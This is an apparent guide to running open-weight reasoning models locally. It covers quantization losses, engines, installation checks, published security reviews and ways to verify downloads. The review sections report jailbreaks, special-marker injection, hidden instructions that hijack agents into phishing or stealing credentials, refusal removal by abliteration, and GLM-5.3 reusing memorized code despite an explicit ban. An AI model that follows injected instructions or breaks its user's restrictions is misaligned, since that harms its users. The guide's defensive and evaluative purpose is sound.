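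Converting a model already released in a 4-bit format to another 4-bit format saves almost no space. The 4-bit GGUF in ubergarm's *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF* averages 4.55 bits per weight and takes up 584 GB, while Moonshot's own format for the closely related Kimi K2.5 averages 4.5 bits. The conversion is still useful to people who want to use llama.cpp, which can't read Moonshot's files directly. For gpt-oss, converting from MXFP4 to Q4_K would make the expert weights about 6% larger and add a second set of rounding errors. According to llama.cpp's documentation, quantizing a model twice can severely reduce its quality.

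Compressing a model well below 4 bits saves memory, but the loss of accuracy varies, and a copy that does well on mathematics can still have lost a lot elsewhere. In *GSQ* (2026), Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues compressed the experts of Kimi K2.6 from 4.5 to 2.13 bits. Its score fell from 90.0 to 87.8 on AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, and from 87.2 to 83.2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They left out other benchmarks because those runs were unstable. The GPQA score of the earlier K2.5 had fallen much further, from 89.3 to 76.6. They suspected the calibration data, which for K2.5 was mostly mathematics and code, and tested this on a smaller Qwen model. Adding general text to the calibration data raised that model's 2-bit GPQA score from 70.7 to 76.8, compared with 83.8 uncompressed.

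### Measured losses

Zhao, Shen and colleagues at China Unicom tested the full R1 at several sizes. DQ3_K_M is their own mixed 3-bit format. The 8-bit column shows results for the original model, which they tested through DeepSeek's hosted service.

| | 8-bit | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_M | DQ3_K_M | Unsloth 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bits | 8 | 4.82 | 3.81 | 3.59 | 2.70 |
| Size | 671 GB | 404 GB | 320 GB | 302 GB | 228 GB |
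| AIME 2024 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPQA | 69.6 | 70.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 | 68.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.2 | 62.4 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 61.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.0 | 90.1 | 89.9 | 91.0 | 89.7 |
| Weighted average, nine tests | 85.8 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 85.0 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and scores varied by 3 to 6 points between repeated runs. The weighted average also makes the losses look smaller, because more than half of it comes from three general-knowledge tests whose scores barely change with compression. Still, 4 bits looks safe for most uses, and standard Q3_K_M looks like a poor choice, since two smaller files did better.

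The good 2-bit result does not apply to all 2-bit files. Zhao, Shen and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3 in llama.cpp's standard 2-bit format, and its AIME score fell from 38.3 to 15.4. The March 2025 version's score fell from 57.9 to 31.3. Unsloth's choice of which matrices to protect probably explains much of the difference, but the researchers did not test both formats on the same model. They also did not test Unsloth's 1.58-bit copy of R1.

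Smaller reasoning models show a similar pattern down to 4 bits and a steeper drop after that. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, including R1's distilled versions. Using 8 bits for both the weights and the intermediate results barely lowered scores, while 4-bit weights lowered them by around one point and 3-bit weights often by three or more. Scores fell up to four times as much on harder problems as on easy ones, so a few successful chats are poor evidence that a copy is sound.

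Heavily compressed models also tend to write more. When Dadgarnia and colleagues tested Unsloth's copies of Qwen3-8B on GPQA, the Q2_K copy used 66% more tokens than the original, while its score fell from 58.4 to 46.5. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), 3-bit copies of a reasoning model wrote about 22% more than the original, and 4-bit copies wrote 3 to 7% more. The extra tokens can cancel out the speed gained from further compression, which is small at low bit counts. In llama.cpp's tests, an 8-billion-parameter model ran at 29 tokens a second at 16 bits, 72 at Q4_K_M and 80 at IQ1_S.

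### Do bigger models tolerate compression better?

Within one family of models, larger models usually lose less performance when compressed. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) found that smaller models lost more with every method it tested. Dadgarnia and colleagues used GPTQ to compress two Llama 3.1 models to about 3 bits. The 8-billion-parameter model lost an average of 14.5 points over five tests, and the 70-billion-parameter model lost 2.0. With their own method, which chooses the rounding more carefully, the losses were 1.4 and 1.0 points. Switching to the better method reduced the small model's loss about as much as switching to the larger model did.

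Across model families, size is a bad predictor of how much a model loses to compression. In Zhao, Shen and colleagues' tests, Q3_K_M lowered R1's weighted average by 1.8% but lowered the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's by only 0.7%. V3's fell by 0.5%, even though V3 has exactly the same size and architecture as R1. The gap between R1 and V3 may just be noise, but training could also matter. Liu and colleagues found that distilled models withstood compression better than QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek trained R1.

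For someone with a fixed amount of memory, it is more useful to compare a large compressed model with a small uncompressed one. Llama 70B at about 2 bits takes up roughly 22 GB and scored 75.6 with Dadgarnia and colleagues' method but 57.4 with GPTQ. The uncompressed 8B model takes up 16 GB and scored 73.7. So the larger model is worth choosing at 4 bits, but at 2 bits only if someone has benchmarked that particular copy. A later section covers backdoors designed to appear only after quantization, which benchmarks can't rule out.

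### Choosing an engine

The choice of engine depends mostly on the hardware and the number of users.

| Engine | Weight files | Hardware | Best suited to | Remote code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | GGUF | CPUs, Apple computers, most GPUs, or a mix | One person or a few | Not for running a GGUF |
| Ollama | GGUF, or models from its own library | Much the same | One person who wants a simple setup | Not for running a GGUF |
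| vLLM | Mainly safetensors | Server GPUs, usually several for a large model | Many users at once | Depends on the model |
| SGLang | Mainly safetensors | Server GPUs, usually several for a large model | Many users at once | Depends on the model |

llama.cpp is the natural choice when the model has to spread over a graphics card and ordinary memory. It also gives the most control over where each part goes. Ollama hides most of those settings, which is convenient until one of them is wrong. vLLM and SGLang process many users' requests together, so that one pass over the weights serves several people. They do much the same job, and the best reason to pick one is that the model's developer has published a working command for it. Moonshot recommends vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers for Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* page has guides for Ollama and for LM Studio, a desktop application.

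New models often need a new version of the engine. vLLM's instructions for *Kimi K3* require a special container image that works only with version 13 of Nvidia's CUDA software, and the smallest setup uses eight GPUs. An engine that starts without errors may still handle a new format badly, which is one reason to test the installation.

Only some models need the trust_remote_code setting in vLLM and SGLang. gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 don't, because the engines and the Transformers library already contain the code they require. R1 probably doesn't need it with recent versions of this software either, even though its repository includes Python files. Kimi K2 does, because its tokenizer is a Python file in Moonshot's repository. It's best to leave the setting off unless the engine refuses to load the model, and to read the repository's Python files before turning it on. llama.cpp users who convert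 Kimi K2 themselves should also read its tokenizer file, since the conversion script runs the same code.

### The first run

The first step is to copy the developer's settings for generating text. The main one is the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token. Moonshot recommends 1.0 for Kimi K2 Thinking, as OpenAI does for gpt-oss, while Zhao, Shen and colleagues ran R1 at 0.6. gpt-oss also has a reasoning level, which the user sets with a line in the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the conversation. The reasoning level matters more than any sensible compression. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b scores 50.4 on AIME 2025 at low, 80.0 at medium and 92.5 at high.

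The context length must be large enough to hold the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Desktop programs often default to a few thousand tokens to save memory, which is far too few for a reasoning model on hard problems. For example, gpt-oss-20b averaged over 20,000 tokens per AIME problem, and Moonshot allowed Kimi K2 Thinking up to 96,000.

The template is harder to check because the engine normally applies it without showing the result. The user can have the engine print the exact text it sends to the model for a short conversation and compare it with the developer's example. The conversation should include a tool call, because templates most often fail there. With gpt-oss, the software needs to include the model's earlier reasoning in the prompt between tool calls, but should remove it once the model has given its final answer.

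The last step is to test the installation against published results. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) describes a two-part test for gpt-oss. First, a short script sends requests that require tool calls. A sound installation should produce no invalid requests and succeed over 90% of the time, whether success means passing at least one of several tries or all of them. The user then runs AIME with 16 attempts per problem, or GPQA with 8, and compares the score with OpenAI's published score. Willison (2025), in *TIL*, ran the AIME test with gpt-oss-20b on a MacBook Pro in about three and a half hours, after raising the context limit.

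The repeated attempts are necessary. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 16 attempts at each give 480 answers. If the true score is 92.5%, the standard error is at most:

√(0.925 × 0.075 ÷ 480) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

A measured score of 91 is then normal, while a score of 85 suggests a fault. With one attempt per problem, the standard error could be as high as 4.8 points, so a score of 85 would be very weak evidence of a fault.

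It is also sensible to allow for differences in the test itself. Zhao, Shen and colleagues measured R1 about two points below DeepSeek's published scores on AIME, GPQA and a third test, even when using DeepSeek's own service. For V3 on Tencent's service, the gap on GPQA was seven points. A user with a compressed copy should compare its scores with results for the same format where they exist, and otherwise allow another point or two at 4 bits.

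Coding benchmarks are a poor first test because the result depends heavily on the harness, the program that gives the model tools and carries out its calls. OpenAI reports 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, but the benchmark's public leaderboard lists it at 26%. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) found that the model in the leaderboard run made 860 calls to an editing tool that the harness did not provide. Mavrin worked out which tools OpenAI had probably used in training, supplied them in the harmony format, and got 60.4% with gpt-oss-20b, against a published 60.7%. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) used one carefully built harness and matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. Developers therefore seem mostly honest about their scores, and a large shortfall usually comes from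 the setup.

### Tracing a low score

A wrong template often causes visible errors in the model's output. The answer may contain stray markers, reasoning may be mixed into the final answer, or the model may continue past its answer and write the user's next message. Smaller template mistakes mainly affect tool use, such as when the model calls tools that don't exist or formats arguments incorrectly. Short factual questions don't make a useful test because the model may still answer them well with a wrong template.

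If the context is too short, the model reasons sensibly but gets cut off before giving a result, so it solves easy problems but scores zero on long ones. Counting the answers that hit the limit is a quick way to check for this. In a long conversation, some programs instead drop the oldest text without warning, and the model may stop following instructions it was given earlier.

A bad conversion can produce gibberish or endless repetition from the first message, or it can do subtler damage, lowering scores mainly on hard problems and making the model's reasoning longer. Users can confirm that the conversion is at fault by trying another copy, preferably one with more bits per weight, with the same engine and settings. llama.cpp can also measure how far a copy's token probabilities differ from the original's on the same text (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). This is more sensitive than a benchmark,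 but somebody has to run the original once to get the comparison figures, and for R1 that takes a machine with about 700 GB of memory.

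## What outside security reviews have tested

Security companies and government institutes have published many reviews of open-weight models, which users can read before running their own checks. A reviewer who calls a model insecure may mean that people can misuse it, that outsiders can turn it against its own user, that it writes unsafe code or slanted answers with no attacker involved, that the code shipped with it is unsafe, or that something is hidden in its weights. Most reviewers have studied misuse, which matters a lot to the public but is a small part of the risk to someone who runs a model privately.

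### HiddenLayer's review of DeepSeek-R1

The security company HiddenLayer published the broadest early review, *DeepSh\*t* (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025), ten days after R1's release. The team used an automated attack tool and one that compares network structures, and also examined the release by hand.

Martin and colleagues first compared the SHA-256 hashes of files in the R1 and V3 repositories. R1's two Python files and its index of the weight shards matched V3's. They took this as strong evidence that R1 has V3's architecture. It also means that DeepSeek had already released R1's code with V3, so a single review of the code covers both models. The match does not show that the code is harmless, and it gives no information about the weights, which the index does not contain.

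They then read the Python code, because R1 needed the trust_remote_code setting at the time. They found nothing overtly malicious or suspicious, but warned that DeepSeek could change the code at any moment and that the finding might not hold for modified copies. A search for "deepseek-r1" on the hub already returned more than a thousand models.

This evidence is useful but hard to apply to a particular download, because Martin and colleagues did not publish the hashes or name the revision they read. A user would have to search the repository's history for the files that were current in late January 2025. The word "overtly" also limits the finding, because a reader can spot code that sends passwords to a stranger much more easily than a security hole that looks like an honest mistake.

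The review contains little about the weights. Martin and colleagues noted that safetensors files have no known way to run code when they load. They also analysed the structure of a distilled Qwen model that Microsoft planned to put on PCs, and found the same repeating patterns as in Llama, Mistral and other open models. This structural analysis could not reveal what the model had learned, and the model was not R1 itself.

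The rest of the review concerned R1's behaviour, where the results were much worse:

- Old tricks for getting around its refusals worked, including one that was two years old and that most newer models resist.
- R1 uses special markers to separate its reasoning and its tool results from the user's text. By putting these markers in their own text, the testers got R1 to repeat false statements as if they were its own thoughts or came from a tool.
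- The automated tool got R1 to reveal its system prompt, abandon its assigned task and produce output that could attack a website or database.
- Some harmless requests, such as one for a program that decodes base64 text, often sent the reasoning into a loop until the request timed out.
- R1 refused in English to say where Tiananmen Square is, but answered in Chinese.
- It sometimes claimed that OpenAI had developed it, which raised questions about its training data.

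Martin and colleagues advised against using R1 in production, even locally, until other researchers had examined it more thoroughly. HiddenLayer sells scanning and testing products, which the review recommends, so it had some incentive to report problems. That makes the clean result on the code a little more credible.

### Misuse

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The day after HiddenLayer's review, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1 with 50 common jailbreak prompts. R1 blocked none of them, according to Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, while OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26% of the time. Fifty prompts is a small test, but it is enough to show that R1's refusals were very weak. If R1 had blocked even 10% of such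 prompts, the chance of seeing no blocks in 50 attempts would have been:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

The longest series of reviews comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its revised version R1-0528, and V3.1) with four US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, but with a common jailbreak it still responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

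At least one Chinese model has done better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each of which stated a malicious purpose clearly, and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the most effective jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

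The model complied far more often when nobody stated a harmful purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known browser flaws, with up to 300 messages for each, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

#### What the models can do for an attacker

Reviews in 2026 have focused more on how much a model could help an attacker. Several of them use ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark runs the attack and checks for 16 effects, from a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. A model's score is the share of these effects it achieved across all the tasks.

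Three of the models have scores from more than one evaluator. Z.ai's scores come from the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Japanese scores, and CAISI's scores for GLM-5.3, come from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

| Evaluator | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | – | about 61% (best of three attempts) |
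| UK AI Security Institute with CAISI | 24% | 32% | – |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first setup | 17.5% | – | 3.8% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, revised setup | 21.0% | – | 52.1% |

The 3.8% score resulted from a measurement fault. In 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 never called the tool that scores the attacks, so any attacks it had built weren't counted. The score rose to 52.1% after the Japanese institute changed three settings that control how the test program handles the model's reasoning. The institute changed them all at once, so it can't tell which one mattered. Faulty setups also lower scores on ordinary benchmarks, but the error is more dangerous in a security review because it makes a capable model look harmless.

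Scores on known flaws can also be too high, because the models may have seen the flaws, the patches or even finished attacks in their training data. In a related test, the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. ExploitBench also runs V8 alone, without the browser's other defences, so a high score does not mean that a model can break into an up-to-date browser.

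The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is UK AISI's main published test of a single open-weight model. They used ExploitBench and a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for triggering alarms. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

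K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on its target in ExploitBench. A month later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which ran arbitrary code in seven of the 41 tasks in the revised Japanese test. Early in October, the Japanese institute had reported, based on GLM-5.2, that open-weight models had only limited ability to build advanced attacks. It published the much higher GLM-5.3 result later that month.

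According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, the UK institute has also compared open and closed models more generally and found that the gap in cyber capability shrank during 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

CAISI published an assessment on 17 September 2026 that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model's safeguards for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so an independent check is useful. Irregular tested the released weights on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused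 none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

### When the user can remove the refusals

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that GLM-5.2's users can remove its safety controls. One method, abliteration, alters the weights so that the model largely stops refusing requests. CAISI did not test models altered this way, and it treats its misuse results as a lower bound because they cover only what people can achieve with prompts.

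This objection is largely right about a determined attacker who has a copy of the weights. Refusal tests are still useful to an organisation that offers an unmodified model to strangers, for example as a chatbot on its website, because those users can only try to get past the refusals by typing prompts. For someone running R1 alone on a Mac, the 94% figure mostly means that the model will rarely turn down a request.

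Removing a model's refusals and testing what it can then do measures the risk of releasing its weights far better than counting refusals does. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. According to the model card, the company trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology and hacking tasks. The altered model still did not reach what OpenAI calls "High" capability in either field, though OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already came close to the altered model's score. That comparison dates from August 2025 and is now well out of date.

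Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai wanted time to test it and strengthen its controls. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's cyber capability developed faster than Z.ai expected. Vetted security partners took part in the testing. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said they knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

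That article also lists the protections Z.ai added: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring are separate from the weights, so people who download the model get only the refusal training. The model refused nothing in Irregular's test of the released weights, which suggests that this training gives little protection.

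### Turning the model against its user

Agent hijacking matters much more to a private user who connects the model to email, files or a command line. In its September 2025 tests, CAISI ran agents in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those based on the US frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole the user's login details.

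A user cannot tell from the ratio alone how often an attack would succeed. The ratio also compares DeepSeek with US frontier models, so it doesn't help much in choosing between R1 and another open-weight model.

CAISI's 2026 report on GLM-5.2 describes a hijacking test in which an agent worked in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar events and documents, one of which contained a hidden attack. CAISI combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions, for 12 combinations. For each model and combination, it tried 31 publicly known attacks on one set of scenarios, picked the most effective and measured it on a separate set. The first set imitates the practice a real attacker might do beforehand, and the second checks that the attack's earlier success wasn't just luck.

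None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system search for attacks tailored to each model, repeating the search five times. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, but it is probably the better guide to how a model would hold up against a serious attacker, because a developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public.

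CAISI has not run these tests for every model it has reviewed. Its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covers cyber skills, software engineering, science, mathematics and censorship, but includes no hijacking or jailbreak results. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability on nine benchmarks and compared costs. Two months later, it included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 as comparison models in its security tests of GLM-5.2. A model's hijacking results may therefore appear in a report about a different model.

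A model can also ignore its user's restrictions even when no outsider interferes. In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory, word for word, although the instructions explicitly prohibited it, and used that code to reach correct answers. According to Pogorelec, Irregular advises testing how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it wider access. This is more important for a model that can also attack computers, because it could use a command line to do so.

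### Unsafe code and slanted answers

The security company CrowdStrike studied whether politically sensitive words make R1 write less secure code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The researchers added an irrelevant detail to the system prompt, such as that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They used 121 variants of the prompt and sent each combination of task and variant five times:

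121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 prompts per model

A language model then rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person had also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike tested the weights of the full R1 model directly, not DeepSeek's app.

When the prompt had no added detail, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When it described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. That is about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike's headline gives as "up to 50%".

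The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each variant produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so the comparison is between 68 vulnerable answers and about 48. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 ÷ 250) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

The difference of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors. With 120 variants to compare against the baseline, chance alone would produce three or four differences at least that large. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several variants but does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

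There are still good reasons to think that R1 treats these topics differently. The effects CrowdStrike highlights involve Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and a Chinese developer has legal reasons to shape a model's answers on these topics. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied, a difference far too large to be chance. In some of these cases R1 wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, and then gave only a one-line refusal.

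In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. In one example, the site stored passwords properly but never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

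CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour unintentionally makes it behave badly elsewhere. Training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line might have given it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. CrowdStrike had no way to test this explanation, but users need to review R1's code whatever the cause. The smaller, distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model had similar biases, often stronger ones, so switching to it would not solve the problem.

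CAISI tests for slanted answers by comparing a model's output with a list of Chinese Communist Party narratives. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading narratives as the US reference models. It later found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so it makes sense to check a model in the languages it will be used in. CAISI expanded the question set between the two evaluations, so their scores are not directly comparable.

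### How far to trust CAISI's comparisons

CAISI's reviews contain much of the best evidence on hijacking, but their framing is political. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI carried out the evaluation in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to assess Chinese models. That task gives CAISI a reason to look harder for faults in Chinese models and to publicise the ones it finds. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that governing powerful AI requires technically credible institutions and that competition will not achieve it. It also warns the UK against copying any tighter US restrictions, since British startups depend on cheap open-weight models.

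The results are less one-sided than the press release. CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than other open-weight models, Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English, and V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI chose the benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results. Other evaluators have reached similar conclusions where their tests overlap with CAISI's. HiddenLayer and Cisco found R1 easy to jailbreak, and Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores are close to CAISI's.

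The hijacking results have less support because CAISI's hijacking test is private, so outsiders can't repeat it to check the 12-fold difference. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models include gpt-oss only as a reference, so they are not a full security review of gpt-oss.

A second objection is that CAISI's security and misuse tests for GLM-5.2 compared bare models with complete services. CAISI left on the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic run around their models, while the Chinese models ran without any. CAISI replies that this matches what people would actually use, since a customer of Anthropic gets the filters and someone who downloads GLM-5.2 does not. The comparison is fair if the choice is between a hosted service and a local model. However, it does not show that GLM-5.2's weights are worse than those of the closed models, and a local user who adds filters may narrow the gap. For the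 main capability tests, CAISI had the closed models' extra filters turned off because it wanted to know the most that each model could do.

CAISI downloaded the open weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using the developers' hosted services. For GLM-5.2, it used the 8-bit version and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out a faulty setup. The results should therefore carry over to a local copy in the same format. CAISI did not test any 2-bit copies, which might refuse less often or be vulnerable to different attacks.

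### The shipped code and the weights

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report describes every benchmark it used. These benchmarks measure capability, hijacking and misuse. The report includes no search for hidden triggers and no audit of the code in the repository. Neither check appears in the published findings on DeepSeek's models, Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro and Kimi K3, or in the results from Cisco, Irregular and the Japanese institute.

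HiddenLayer's reading of R1's Python files is the only code audit among these reviews. It covers only R1's files as they were at the time, so it doesn't cover other models' code, such as the Python tokenizer that Kimi K2 needs.

CrowdStrike's study comes closest to a search for triggers, because it tested whether particular words change the model's behaviour. But the researchers chose words they already expected to be sensitive, and someone who planted a backdoor would probably avoid such obvious ones. They also looked only for insecure code and refusals, so they would have missed a trigger that made R1 do something else.

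None of these reviewers reported a planted backdoor in R1 or any of the other models. This is only mildly reassuring, because hardly any of them looked for one. In the table below, "cyber skill" means a review measured how well the model can attack computers, and a dash means the findings described above include no such test.

| Review | Model | Misuse | Hijacking | Unsafe code or slanted answers | Shipped code | Hidden behaviour in the weights |
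|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues, January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Jailbreaks | Some prompt attacks | Both, in examples | Read by hand | – |
| Cisco and University of Pennsylvania, January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 50 jailbreak prompts | – | – | – | – |
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Jailbreaks, cyber skill | Yes | Slanted answers | – | – |
| CrowdStrike, November 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | Unsafe code | – | 121 prompt variants, chosen in advance |
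| CAISI, November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber skill | – | Slanted answers | – | – |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber skill | – | – | – | – |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Jailbreaks, cyber skill | Yes | – | – | – |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Refusals, cyber skill | – | – | – | – |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber skill | – | – | – | – |
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Safeguards, cyber skill | – | – | – | – |
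| Irregular, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Refusals, cyber skill | – | – | – | – |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber skill | – | – | – | – |

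## Making sure the download is genuine

HiddenLayer's reading of R1's Python code and CAISI's test results apply to a user's copy of a model only if it has the same files. Checking this takes six steps:

1. Open the developer's own website and follow its link to the repository.
2. Choose a revision and note its full ID.
3. Download that revision by its ID, not just by the model's name.
4. Compute the SHA-256 hash of every file and compare it with the published one.
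5. Save the repository name, revision ID and hashes somewhere other than the machine that runs the model.
6. Repeat all of this for every update.

### Finding the right repository

Searching Hugging Face for a model by name is risky because names are easy to imitate. By mid-2025, 1,574 of its roughly one million models had names suspiciously close to those of the 100 most downloaded. About 160 of these (10%) also had suspicious or harmful features, so the larger number overstates the attacks, though it also excludes imitations of less popular models. Of 127,011 organisation accounts, 302 had look-alike names, and 4.8% of those showed clear malicious intent.

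One such account was "facebook-llama", which sounds like part of Meta. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* reports that loading one of the account's models with `trust_remote_code` turned on ran hidden code that contacted an outside website.

High download and like counts don't show that a model is genuine. In May 2026 HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, with a nearly identical description, and contained a program that steals information. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, it had over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thinks these figures were almost certainly fake. The account was called "Open-OSS", and links from OpenAI's website would not have led to it.

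Someone else can also take over an address that used to be correct. When the owner of a Hugging Face account deletes it, anyone can register the name again and upload a model at the old address. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for models with abandoned names in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. It found several in each, registered one of the names per service, and uploaded a model containing its own code. Both services ran the code, which gave the team remote access. Google has scanned for such models daily since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, but the team also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models with abandoned names.

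Takeovers are harder to notice if the developer moved the model to a new account before deleting the old one. The hub redirects requests to the new address, so programs that use the old address keep working. If somebody then registers the old account name and uploads a model under the same address, those programs start downloading that model. This is a bigger risk for small projects and community conversions than for DeepSeek or OpenAI, which are unlikely to abandon their accounts.

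### Pinning a revision and comparing hashes

A program that requests a model only by name gets the latest version, which may change. Every revision on the hub has a 40-character ID, and Unit 42 recommends pinning, which means including that ID in the request, as the `revision` setting in the Transformers library allows. Pinning also helps against account takeovers. If an attacker recreates a repository with altered files, the new revisions have different IDs, so a request for the old ID fails instead of downloading the altered model.

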